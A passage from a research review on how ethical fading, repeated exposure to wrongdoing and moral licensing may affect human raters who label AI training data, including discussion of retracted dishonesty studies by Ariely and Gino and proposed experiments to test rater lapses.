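Chui and Grieder's second study, with 360 students, measured moral judgments directly. Before anyone had played, students who read about the very strong system judged stealing more unethical than those who read about the weak one. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations before play and 0.31 after ten rounds. So sanctions don't always displace moral concerns, and a reliable system may even convey that the behavior is wrong. The study had no group without a system, so it doesn't show whether the weak system made stealing seem more acceptable than no system would have.

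The form of a penalty may matter as well as its strength. Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, gave 480 participants either a version of the pollution scenario or one about disclosing bad news to investors. When the penalty fell on the manager personally, participants who would have to admit fault were more likely to see the decision as an ethical one, and more likely to comply, than those who would only pay.

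This research predicts that light penalties will lead raters to weigh costs instead of asking what is right. Suppose a vendor checks 5% of labels and deducts 50 cents for each fault the rater missed. Overlooking a fault then costs the rater 2.5 cents on average, while spending three minutes checking a medical claim costs a dollar of working time at $20 an hour. A rater who regards checking as a duty won't compare these amounts, but one who does will skip the check.

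However, the prediction assumes that raters see a moral decision at first. Someone doing piecework for an unnamed client may have seen the work as business from the start. A small penalty then has no moral motive to displace, so it should help slightly or do nothing. Light penalties are therefore most likely to backfire with the most conscientious raters, such as doctors who took the work because they wanted medical chatbots to be safe.

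### What people expect to do and what they do

If fading happens while people are deciding, they may not predict it. Rees and colleagues summarize a model that Tenbrunsel, Diekmann, Wade-Benzoni and Bazerman published in 2010, which divides a decision into prediction, action and recollection. When people predict their behavior, the "should" self dominates, and they think about their principles and the kind of person they would like to be. When they act, the "want" self dominates, and they think about what makes sense right now. Afterwards the "should" self returns, and people remember their actions as closer to their values than they were. In a University of Notre Dame article about the paper, Tenbrunsel said that people "believe they behaved ethically when they didn't".

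The rater who believes in warning people about drug interactions would probably say during training, sincerely, that she'd never approve an answer without the warning. When she is labeling, she may just want to finish the batch. If the model holds for raters, their answers to hypothetical questions and their accounts of past work will both make them look more careful than their labels do. A developer could check this by asking raters how they would label certain borderline answers, then slipping the same answers into their ordinary queue some weeks later.

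A gap between the two would not establish fading. The rater might have noticed the danger and decided she was too tired to deal with it, or she might have underestimated how hard the fault would be to spot among forty other answers.

### Repeated wrongs seem less serious

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments, with 3,301 people, that test one form of gradual numbing. Participants judged wrongdoing less harshly if they had already read the same description of it. Repetition weakened their negative feelings, and weaker feelings were associated with milder judgments.

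The effect is reliable but small. According to the online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, repetition lowered ratings of how unethical an act was by 3.1 points on a 100-point scale in two of Effron's experiments, which had 1,261 participants in total. In a follow-up with 1,003 people, where each repetition came from a different news outlet, ratings fell by 1.9 points (0.11 standard deviations). In another with 807 people, who saw different social media users share the same headline, they fell by 3.1 points (0.15 standard deviations).

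Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, looked for the effect in daily life. For 15 days, they sent headlines to the phones of 607 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do small online tasks for pay. Some headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, the workers rated the wrongdoing in headlines they had seen before as less unethical than the wrongdoing in new ones. The more often they had seen a headline, the more lenient their judgments generally were. The researchers had expected a logarithmic pattern, in which going from one viewing to two has as much effect as going from eight to sixteen. Vanderbilt University (2023) reports that repetition also made the workers less angry and made the headlines seem less unusual, and that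 both changes were associated with milder judgments.

We can infer that long exposure to harmful answers lowers raters' severity ratings, with most of the drop coming early. Suppose a rater flags every answer she scores above 50 out of 100 for harm, and her scores are spread evenly over the scale. If her scores fell by three points, about 3 in 100 decisions would change, all from flagged to unflagged. The error would be small, but most raters would make it in the same direction. It would largely cancel out when raters compare two answers with the same fault, and would matter more when one answer is harmful and the other is only dull.

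These experiments may also understate the effect on raters, because they compared repeated headlines with new ones rated by the same person. If reading about one scandal after another numbs people to wrongdoing in general, it lowers both sets of ratings and the comparison misses it. The experiments may instead overstate the effect, because participants saw the same description again, while raters mostly see different answers that share a type of harm. The closest match in rating work is comparing several answers to one prompt, where the same bad advice can appear repeatedly.

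Two other results suggest that working conditions matter. Effron found that the effect disappeared when participants were told to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion, and a detailed rubric might have the same result. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) told participants that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, a kind of information raters don't normally have about an answer. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings but no longer softened their judgments.

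Repetition also made false headlines seem truer to participants in Pillai and colleagues' study, so a rater who checks facts may come to believe an invented claim after seeing it in many answers.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Ethical fading also implies that raters will underweight harm when their guidelines cover only quality or instruction-following. Katya's second project, with its scores for instruction-following and tone, is an example. Suppose a user asks for a 500-calorie-a-day diet, and one answer gives a neat meal plan while the other explains why the diet is dangerous. The meal plan follows the instruction better, and a rater concentrating on that criterion may never consider how the plan could harm the user.

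If the designers wanted to measure only instruction-following, her label is correct. They make a mistake if they later use it as evidence of which answer is better overall. Fading can therefore affect the people who write the guidelines as well as those who follow them.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this prediction. The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartments and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Two groups of Mechanical Turk workers then judged 2,000 images or comments for each code, with 20 people from each group judging each item. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a yes to any feature as a violation. The other group read the code and said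 whether the item broke it.

The group asked about features found more violations, but it should have found fewer if a technical question makes people overlook what is wrong. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling people what the judgment was about, for instance whether the clothes were suitable for an office, did not remove the gap.

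Part of the gap may be arithmetic. If people wrongly see a feature 5% of the time, three separate questions will produce a false violation about 14% of the time. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 11 of the 12 individual features also received more "yes" answers from the group asked about facts. (This check isn't perfect either, since the other group picked out features as reasons for a verdict.)

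Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether a rule was broken give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm somebody. On this reading, raters did pay moral attention, and it made them more lenient because they focused on the person who might be accused unfairly. But the gaps were largest for meals and dogs and smallest for forum comments and clothes, where a person's own conduct is most directly at issue. It is also unclear whether raters would give a chatbot the same benefit of the doubt.

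The result counts against the simple claim that factual wording makes people miss harm. It is weaker evidence about guidelines that leave harm out, because the workers who answered factual questions still had to look for each prohibited feature, whereas a rater who scores only tone and instruction-following is not prompted to look for any. To test that case, a study would need a third group that judges overall quality without being told about the features, and would count how often its members object to them anyway. For now, fading remains a plausible prediction about what raters do when nobody asks about harm. When somebody does ask, the exact question matters, so rewording it is one possible remedy.

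In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels also found more violations than people who judged the rule directly. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% random noise to the training labels. A safety filter built this way could block answers that its own raters would have allowed. If raters never considered harm, a model trained on their labels would probably err in the opposite direction and allow harmful answers.

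## Moral licensing: whether good deeds excuse later lapses

In moral licensing, an earlier good deed leads to a later lapse. For example, a rater who has just rejected six harmful answers might let the seventh pass even though she sees what is wrong with it. Ethical fading can't explain this lapse, because she has been thinking about harm the whole time.

The evidence for moral licensing has weakened a great deal since 2015, and for people who work alone online it now suggests roughly no effect. If licensing were common in rating work, the raters who catch the most harm would be the most tempted to relax.

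### Credits, credentials and consistency

Psychologists explain licensing in two ways. One is the credits account, in which good deeds are like bank deposits that people draw on when they do something wrong. People still regard the later act as wrong, but feel that their earlier good deeds make up for it. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this to buying carbon offsets before harming the environment, which compensates for the harm without making the act itself any less harmful.

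In the credentials account, the good deed changes how people interpret the next act. Xiao and colleagues cite an observation that restaurants with a dress code were more likely to turn away an underdressed Black couple if they had already turned away a white one. After the first refusal, staff presumably felt confident that the second would look like enforcing the dress code.

After catching six bad answers, a rater drawing on moral credits might think she can skip checking the next one. A rater relying on moral credentials might think that because she is strict about harm, any answer that seems acceptable to her must be acceptable. Rees and colleagues' definition of bounded ethicality requires that people be unaware of their lapses, which is true only of the second rater.

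Moral consistency is the opposite pattern, in which one good deed leads to another. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to donate blood. Similarly, a rater who has rejected six harmful answers might come to see herself as careful and judge the seventh more strictly.

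### The founding experiment

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, had two groups of Princeton students judge five sexist statements as right or wrong. The first group read claims about "most" women, such as that most women are not really smart, and the second read the same claims about "some" women, which are harder to reject. The first group rejected an average of 4.15 statements and the second rejected 2.49. A third group read no statements.

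All the students then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the job suited one gender better. A 4 was neutral, and higher numbers favored men. Men who had rejected the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men in the "some" group and 4.6 for men who had read nothing. Women averaged about 4.4 in all three groups, which Monin and Miller had not expected.

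Monin and Miller also tested whether just reading sexist statements makes people more willing to sound sexist. They asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. The wording of the statements then made no difference to the men's views about the job, so the effect seems to have depended on rejecting the statements.

The men in this experiment may not have behaved badly. Monin and Miller themselves think the credentials freed the men to answer more honestly. A rater who flags doubtful answers mainly to avoid looking careless might likewise become more honest after rejecting several answers, and her labels might improve.

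### How the evidence weakened

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means that the average person in a licensing group behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group. Effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals were less likely to publish weak results.

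In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for the missing results in two ways. They used PET-PEESE to check whether less precise studies report larger effects and to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find, which was −0.05. They also used a selection model, which estimates how likely nonsignificant results are to be published and adjusts the average effect accordingly, and got 0.18.

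Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high. The selection model assumed that results became easier to publish once they passed the usual significance threshold, but some licensing researchers also counted results that narrowly missed it as support. In an unplanned analysis, Kuper and Bott loosened the threshold to allow for this, and the estimate fell to about 0.05 or less. Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both original estimates.

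The largest replication, in which several laboratories repeated Monin and Miller's first experiment with 3,134 people, found an effect in that range, about 0.15, compared with 0.87 among men in the original. The original researchers replied in *Be careful what you wish for* (2016) that their theory had predicted only an overall effect, and that the unexpected difference between men and women was what failed to replicate. That is a fair point about the theory, but the effect was still much smaller than the one that made licensing famous.

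Other replications found little or no licensing. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* tested the finding that people who write about their own good traits then give less to charity, and found no support for it in samples of 105 students, 150 students and 940 Mechanical Turk workers. Xiao and colleagues repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 people. Participants first chose among job applicants, and the best applicant was a woman or a Black man for some groups and a white man for the others. In the original experiment, participants who had the chance to pick the woman or the Black man were later more willing to prefer a man or a white person for a different job. The replication found almost no effect for race (0.02 to 0.08) and the opposite effect for gender (−0.38 to −0.50), as moral consistency would predict.

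Replicators may choose famous or doubtful studies, so a few failed replications don't show how a whole field would fare. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, therefore drew studies at random from about 110 that they could run online, and repeated them with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Of the 25 findings they tested, two (8%) showed licensing, one of them only marginally significant, while five (20%) showed consistency and 18 (72%) showed neither. In the original studies, 73% had shown licensing. If good deeds had no effect, about one of the 25 results would be significant by chance, so the five cases of consistency are hard to dismiss as chance.

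Donnelly and colleagues presented the audit in October 2024 and do not appear to have published it in a journal since. Its main limitation is that they ran every replication online.

### Whether anyone is watching

Moral licensing may depend on having an audience. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, sorting the experiments by whether other people could see what participants did.

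| Could others see the participant's choices? | Effects | Participants | Estimate before correction | Estimate corrected for publication bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.00) |
| Others present, but not directly watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) |

(The rows don't add up to the full total because some studies gave too little information to sort.)

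Rotella and colleagues suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one, so people who have already impressed an observer can relax. This would explain why licensing seemed to disappear as psychologists moved their experiments online.

The explanation is plausible but rests on little evidence. The 11 effects in the bottom row come from about 50 people each, and the interval reaches down to zero. Nobody assigned experiments at random to have an audience, so the watched experiments may have differed in other ways. Monin and Miller's third experiment is evidence against the explanation, since participants with credentials spoke more freely even to an audience that didn't know about those credentials. However, Kuper and Bott's dataset lists only 21 participants for that experiment.

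The results also do not clearly favor either credits or credentials. Credentials should help most when an act is open to interpretation, but Rotella and colleagues found no reliable difference between ambiguous and clear-cut acts.

Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects, including some from studies that earlier meta-analyses had left out because their authors had not predicted licensing. They found reliable licensing when researchers measured a bad act, such as cheating (effect size 0.25), but not when they measured a good act that people might withhold, such as donating. It is unclear which kind a rater's lapse resembles, because marking a dangerous answer as safe seems like a bad act, while not bothering to write a warning seems more like withholding a good one.

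*Speaking up, acting out* (2026) examines a situation closer to rating work. It uses data collected over time from employees in Taiwan, some of whom had raised ethical concerns at work. Speaking up was associated with a sense of having earned moral credit, which was associated with more unethical behavior. The link was strongest when supervisors expressed more gratitude and employees felt less accountable. Employees chose whether to speak up, so the study can't establish that speaking up caused the later behavior.

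### What to expect from raters

For raters who work alone online, the evidence supports the prediction that rejecting several harmful answers will make roughly no difference to how they judge the next one. If there is an effect, it could as easily be greater strictness as the greater leniency that the popular version of the theory predicts.

The prediction is less certain for raters who know that a supervisor is following their work. Suppose such a rater normally flags half of borderline answers. If her standards fell by 0.51 standard deviations, she would flag about 31%. If they fell by 0.15, the effect found in the large replication, she would flag 44%, and if there were no effect, she would flag 50%.

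Many online raters are observed in some way. Katya, for example, had both monitoring software and reviewers. But Rotella and colleagues argue that the same person has to see both the good deed and the later act, because a new observer has no good impression to draw on. Software and an anonymous reviewer may not feel like that kind of audience. A reviewer can also reject a careless label, which gives the rater a reason to stay careful. Licensing seems more likely where a team leader knows the raters by name and thanks them for catching harmful answers, or where a red-teamer reports to a client in person.

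All these predictions are inferences from the behavior of people who were not raters. Participants who rejected a sexist statement could take that as evidence of their good character, but a rater who is rejecting a fortieth statement may see it as just part of the job.

### Other reasons why order matters

A developer who looks for licensing in its labels may well find something that resembles it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed labels from 908 people in the United States who each judged up to 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. Raters became more lenient as they went along, as the popular version of licensing predicts.

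Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom instead. Their data can't show whether they're right, because everyone who judged a given batch saw its items in the same order. Repeated exposure to abuse might also have weakened people's reactions, as in Effron's experiments.

Contrast is another possible cause, since a rude answer seems milder after a vicious one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported tending to give a text a lower subjectivity score if it followed several highly subjective ones.

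People may also switch answers because they feel a different one is due. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied crowd workers who judged which of two events had happened first. Reasonably accurate workers tended to avoid repeating their previous answer. If such a worker had a 50% chance of choosing "true" after "false", the chance fell to about 36% after "true". This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Ordering events has no moral content, so a similar pattern in safety labels would not be evidence of licensing.

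Sometimes a judgment shifts towards the previous item, an effect called anchoring or assimilation. *Affective Priming Score* (2025) describes research in which people tended to see a neutral face as happy or unhappy depending on the faces before it. Mathur and colleagues found the same tendency in scores for machine translations. Sentences that followed a poor translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a good one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the sentences in the same order.

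Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns this shared error into random error. Random ordering won't fix a general decline in strictness over a shift, but it spreads the effect about equally across all answers. Comparisons between answers therefore remain fair, but the overall rate of flagged answers is too low.

Finally, raters' standards can drift as they learn what to expect. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers scored items in different orders. Early on, they kept their scores close together, perhaps to leave room for more extreme items. Later, they gave the worst items lower scores and the best item a higher one. Safety raters who did the same would become harsher towards the worst answers, which could hide a licensing effect.

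The order of questions about a single item can matter more than the item's position in a batch. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the question about hate speech came first, and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first.

### An experiment that could tell the causes apart

Random order alone would not identify licensing, because a run of harmful answers changes several things at once. A better experiment would have every rater judge the same borderline answer after one of three randomly assigned runs of ten:

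- One group judges ten clearly harmful answers and rejects them.
- Another reads the same ten answers but only sorts them by topic, such as medicine or weapons.
- The last group judges ten harmless answers.

The sorting group sees as much harmful text as the rejecting group but does no good deed, much like the men who rated Monin and Miller's statements for ambiguity. If the rejecting group is more lenient than the sorting group, contrast with the harmful text probably doesn't explain the difference, unless sorting makes people read less closely. The experiment would also vary whether the run comes early or late in a shift, and whether neutral answers separate it from the borderline answer.

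| Cause | Expected effect on the borderline answer | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | More lenient | Rejecting group more lenient than sorting group, and less willing to do an optional check |
| Contrast or numbing | More lenient | Both groups that read harmful answers more lenient than the harmless group |
| Gambler's fallacy | More lenient | Rejecting group more lenient, but just as willing to do an optional check |
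| Anchoring | Stricter | Rejecting group stricter, with the effect fading after neutral answers |
| Moral consistency | Stricter | Rejecting group stricter and more willing to do an optional check |
| Fatigue | More lenient, if flagging takes effort | All groups more lenient late in a shift |
| Drifting standards | Depends on how severe it is compared with earlier answers | Scores for all answers spread out over the shift |

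The optional check, such as looking up a source in an unrelated answer, is necessary to distinguish moral licensing from the gambler's fallacy, which also depends on what the rater has just decided. The gambler's fallacy should affect her next verdict but not how much effort she puts into a different task.

A study could test Rotella and colleagues' explanation by telling half the raters in each group that a named supervisor is following their decisions. If the study measured only one borderline answer per rater, it would need about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.51, and about 700 per group for an effect of 0.15.

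## Whether people are unaware of these lapses, and how sound the evidence is

An experiment like that could show that raters' standards slip, but not whether raters notice. Rees and colleagues make unawareness part of the definition of bounded ethicality, so a rater who knowingly lets a bad answer pass has a different problem and may need a different remedy.

Since 2021, journals have retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty after other scientists found signs of data tampering.

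### Blind spots or excuses

The main rival to bounded ethicality is self-concept maintenance, which Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed in 2008. According to this theory, people want to gain from cheating but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can excuse to themselves. On this view, a rater who approves a medical answer without checking the dosage knows she hasn't checked it, but tells herself that the answer looked professional or that a reviewer will catch any mistake. If bounded ethicality is right, she may never have thought about the dosage.

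Pittarello, Frătescu and Mathôt (2019), in *Visual saliency influences ethical blind spots and (dis)honesty*, used eye tracking to study ethical blind spots. Sixty students in the Netherlands saw eight digits in a circle and had to report the target, which was the digit a jittery line pointed to. The line also leaned towards a second digit, sometimes so far that it pointed exactly between the two. Half the students earned 6 cents for each correct answer, while the other half earned 1 cent for reporting a 1, 2 cents for a 2 and so on, whether or not they were right.

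Students paid for accuracy reported the target on 72% of trials when the second digit was higher and 73% when it was lower. Students paid according to the digit they reported did so on 34% of trials when the second digit was higher and 60% when it was lower, so they made more mistakes when a mistake would earn them more. They also tended to look early on at the digit they would later report, even when it was the wrong one. Pittarello and colleagues conclude that blind spots arise quickly.

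But Pittarello and colleagues didn't measure whether the students knew what they were doing. Someone who had already decided to lie would also look at the profitable digit, just as students paid for accuracy looked at the digit they were about to report. The researchers describe some blind spots as unintentional and others as a deliberate way of finding an excuse, so their results are compatible with both theories.

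Some of the cheating was probably deliberate. When the second digit was lower than the target, confusing the two would have cost these students money, yet they reported the target less often than the students paid for accuracy did (60% compared with 73%). Many were presumably reporting some other high digit that the line didn't point to, and a few answered "8" almost every time. The further drop to 34% is harder to interpret, because in those trials students could have been confused by the line or used it as an excuse for cheating.

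In a second experiment with 30 students, one of the two digits stood out more from the background. Students reported the target more often when it was the more visible digit, but visibility had a smaller effect when the other digit paid more. That may be because they reported the target so rarely in those trials (14%) that the rate had little room to drop further.

Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether people are aware of their bias. The agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments recognized only a small part of their own bias. But some of the financial advisors in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's study paid to see their commission before the evidence, which seems deliberate. These findings are compatible, because a rater may know that she is avoiding a question without knowing how much this has changed her judgment.

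### Thinking that the rules are for other people

People who don't notice their lapses should have a high opinion of their own conduct. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) tested this in *Bounded research ethicality*, using a survey answered by 11,050 researchers in Sweden. After reading eight rules of good research practice, such as reporting methods openly, the researchers compared themselves with others in their field on a seven-point scale. About 44% rated themselves better than their peers at following good practice, 55% the same, and less than 1% worse. More of them also rated their own field above other fields (29%) than below (8%).

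Lindkvist and colleagues argue that such beliefs must be inflated, because most members of a group can't be better than its median member. This doesn't quite follow, since only 44%, less than a majority, rated themselves better. The ratings could in principle be accurate if 55% of researchers were level with the median and hardly anyone fell below it. It is more likely that many researchers below the median rated themselves too highly. However, only a third of the invited researchers took part, and they may have been unusually conscientious.

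The survey can't settle the dispute about awareness either, because it measured opinions rather than lapses, and people who excuse their own cheating to feel honest would also rate themselves highly. Its practical lesson holds whichever theory is right. As Lindkvist and colleagues point out, people who consider themselves more ethical than their peers will assume that guidelines against bad practice are for other people. If raters are similar, each will see a warning about bias as good advice for the others. A lab that thinks its own raters are more careful than other labs' raters also has less reason to check them. These claims about raters and labs are inferences, since the survey covered only researchers.

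### What penalties can prevent

Penalties can deter a rater who knows she is skipping a check, but they do little to deter people who believe in their own judgments, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued about auditors.

Suppose a group of raters misses 100 faults in a week, 40 of them knowingly. A penalty that deterred every knowing lapse would still leave 60 missed faults, and doubling the penalty would not reduce that number. If self-concept maintenance explained all 100, a large enough penalty could in theory prevent them all, and so could removing the excuses that let raters keep thinking of themselves as honest.

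Penalties may also reduce some lapses that raters are unaware of, because a rater who fears a penalty may read everything more slowly and catch some faults that she would otherwise have overlooked. Penalties can also prevent some willful ignorance, because the decision not to look is conscious. A developer can penalize a rater for not opening a source even if the rater never learns what it contains.

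Penalties may also lead raters to make better excuses. Lindkvist and colleagues describe a model by Chugh and Kern in which people mostly flatter themselves until something threatens their view of themselves as ethical. They may then behave better, or carry on and justify it, for example by making someone else responsible for the consequences. A rater who has lost money over a missed fault could become more careful, or excuse the miss by deciding that the guidelines were unclear.

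Developers could estimate how much of the bias in their feedback is deliberate by offering a random half of the raters a much larger reward for accuracy. Any bias that disappeared would probably have been within the raters' control. Errors that remained could come from unnoticed lapses or from hard questions, and to tell these apart, developers would also need answers from people with no interest in the outcome.

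### The signing-first study

If people lapse because they aren't thinking about ethics at the time, a reminder just before they act ought to help. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In a laboratory study with 101 participants, 37% of those who signed first exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed last. In a field study with 13,488 car insurance customers, those who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles. This looked like honesty, since reporting fewer miles can lower a customer's premium.

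Governments in several countries tried to apply the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new studies with 5,794 participants and no effect in any. The closest replication had 1,235 participants and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations in claimed performance, compared with 1.05 in the original. All five original authors joined in publishing this result. The team also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, and posted the data online.

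Data Colada, a blog by the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, examined the insurance file in 2021 with a group of anonymous researchers. Real drivers mostly cover moderate distances, but in this file every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common and nobody had driven further. Customers had often rounded their earlier odometer readings but never the later ones. Half of the earlier readings were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The bloggers concluded that someone had certainly fabricated data.

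They could not tell from the file who had fabricated the data. Ariely told them that he was the only author in contact with the insurance company, which in their view left Ariely, someone in his lab, or someone at the company as the possible sources. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the paper on September 13, 2021.

### The inquiry into Francesca Gino

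Two years later the bloggers alleged that somebody had also tampered with data from the paper's first laboratory study. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) pointed to eight records that were duplicated or out of order and showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. Traces in the Excel file suggested that someone had moved rows by hand from one experimental group to another. According to the bloggers, Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, was the only author involved in collecting and analyzing these data.

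The study was one of four, each from a different paper by Gino, that they had reported to Harvard in 2021. Harvard investigated, placed Gino on leave in 2023 and asked journals to retract the papers. All four are now retracted. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that the internal investigation found her research on lying and cheating relied on falsified data, and that the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies research misconduct.

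Gino sued Harvard, her former dean and the bloggers in August 2023. *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that a federal judge, Myong Joun, had earlier dismissed her defamation claims because she was a public figure and had not proved malice. On November 2, 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in the case, which canceled a trial planned for December. He found that the university's decision had a "substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". But *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he emphasized he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct.

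The case isn't over. In late November Gino asked Joun to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract, arguing that he had applied the wrong legal standard. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) also reports her assertions that only one of the four allegations fell within Harvard's six-year time limit and that Harvard's own forensic expert disagreed with the timeline behind that finding.

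Harvard is countersuing Gino for defamation and alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset to clear her name. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report by an expert for Harvard who concluded that someone had backdated the file to 2010. Gino has taken down the web post that presented the file but has not withdrawn her claims about it. Harvard has also asked the court for sanctions, alleging that she destroyed evidence. As of November 30, 2026, the court had not decided either matter or entered a final judgment.

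### Which findings depend on these authors

Gino and Ariely have written widely on dishonesty, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the research on bounded ethicality depends on their data. The main papers fall into three groups:

- Both are authors of the retracted signing-first paper. Gino is also an author of the three other retracted papers in the Harvard case, which concern dishonesty and creativity (2014), authenticity (2015) and networking (2020).
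- Ariely is an author of the 2008 paper on self-concept maintenance. Both are authors of two papers which found that people cheat more when their self-control is low (2009 and 2011), and of a 2015 proposal for reducing dishonesty. None of these is among the four papers in the Harvard case.
- Two disputed papers are on other subjects. ynet's *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026) reports that a journal retracted a 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch on deadlines because it could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete. Both authors agreed to the retraction, and Ariely said that he lacked the records and memory to explain the anomalies. In November 2026 Joe, Leif and Uri (2026), in *Data Falsificada #5*, alleged tampering in a 2011 paper on leadership by Grant, Gino and Hofmann.

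Writing a paper with either of them is not evidence of a fault. Uri and colleagues say that, as far as they know, none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data for the four studies they reported on. Several co-authors have since tried to find out who handled the data in her other work. According to The Harvard Crimson (2023), their project contacted 143 academics about 138 papers, and Gino's lawyer called it a "witch hunt". For the signing-first paper, Many Co-Authors' *Paper #100* records that Bazerman and Mazar said Gino was involved in collecting the data for both laboratory studies, while Ariely said he didn't know. The project does not check these answers.

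Neither Gino nor Ariely is an author of the core experiments on the three mechanisms. These include the studies of auditors and forensic experts, Tenbrunsel and Messick's work on weak penalties, Effron's on repetition, and Monin and Miller's on licensing. Bazerman co-wrote both the auditor study and the signing-first paper, but the bloggers are certain that he did not fabricate the insurance data. He also helped lead the studies that overturned the original result.

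The retractions still weaken the case that ethical fading causes lapses. The signing-first result had been striking evidence that bringing ethics to mind at the right moment changes behavior, as one would expect if fading were the cause. The retractions affect the eye-tracking study only slightly. Pittarello and colleagues cited the 2009 and 2011 papers as reasons to expect that people's first impulse is to cheat, but they collected their data from their own students.

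Honest research can also be unreliable, and the evidence for moral licensing shrank without any finding of fraud.

### Ranking the mechanisms

The evidence from people other than raters supports the three mechanisms to different degrees:

1. Motivated blindness has the strongest support. Several independent teams have found that people's judgments lean towards the side they work for or the option that pays them, including among experienced professionals. The evidence that people overlook harm for this reason, and do so without knowing it, is thinner.

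2. Ethical fading comes second. The effect of repetition is reliable but small, and the evidence on penalties and wording is thin or mixed.

3. Moral licensing has the weakest support, because little of the effect survives correction for publication bias, except perhaps when someone is watching.

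## How people behave when they know their choices train an AI

Two teams of researchers ran experiments that resemble rating work more closely than most of the studies behind that ranking. Participants divided money, knowing that an algorithm would learn from their choices. The results seem to conflict. One team found that people chose more selfishly when others were also training the algorithm. The other found that people who knew they were training an AI chose more fairly than people who weren't. Both findings could apply to raters, who usually know that their labels train a model along with many other people's.

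### One choice among many

Pivotality is how much one person's choice determines the outcome. Falk and Szech, in *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality, and Immoral Outcomes*, gave people a choice between killing a mouse for money and saving it. Some people decided alone, while others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one member took the money. People in groups were more likely to choose killing, and the less they thought their own choice mattered, the more likely they were to choose it.

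Group members could easily excuse taking the money by saying that their own refusal was unlikely to save the mice. If each of the other seven had a 40% chance of taking the money, refusing would save the mice only about 3% of the time. A rater could similarly say that a single preference label is unlikely to make a difference.

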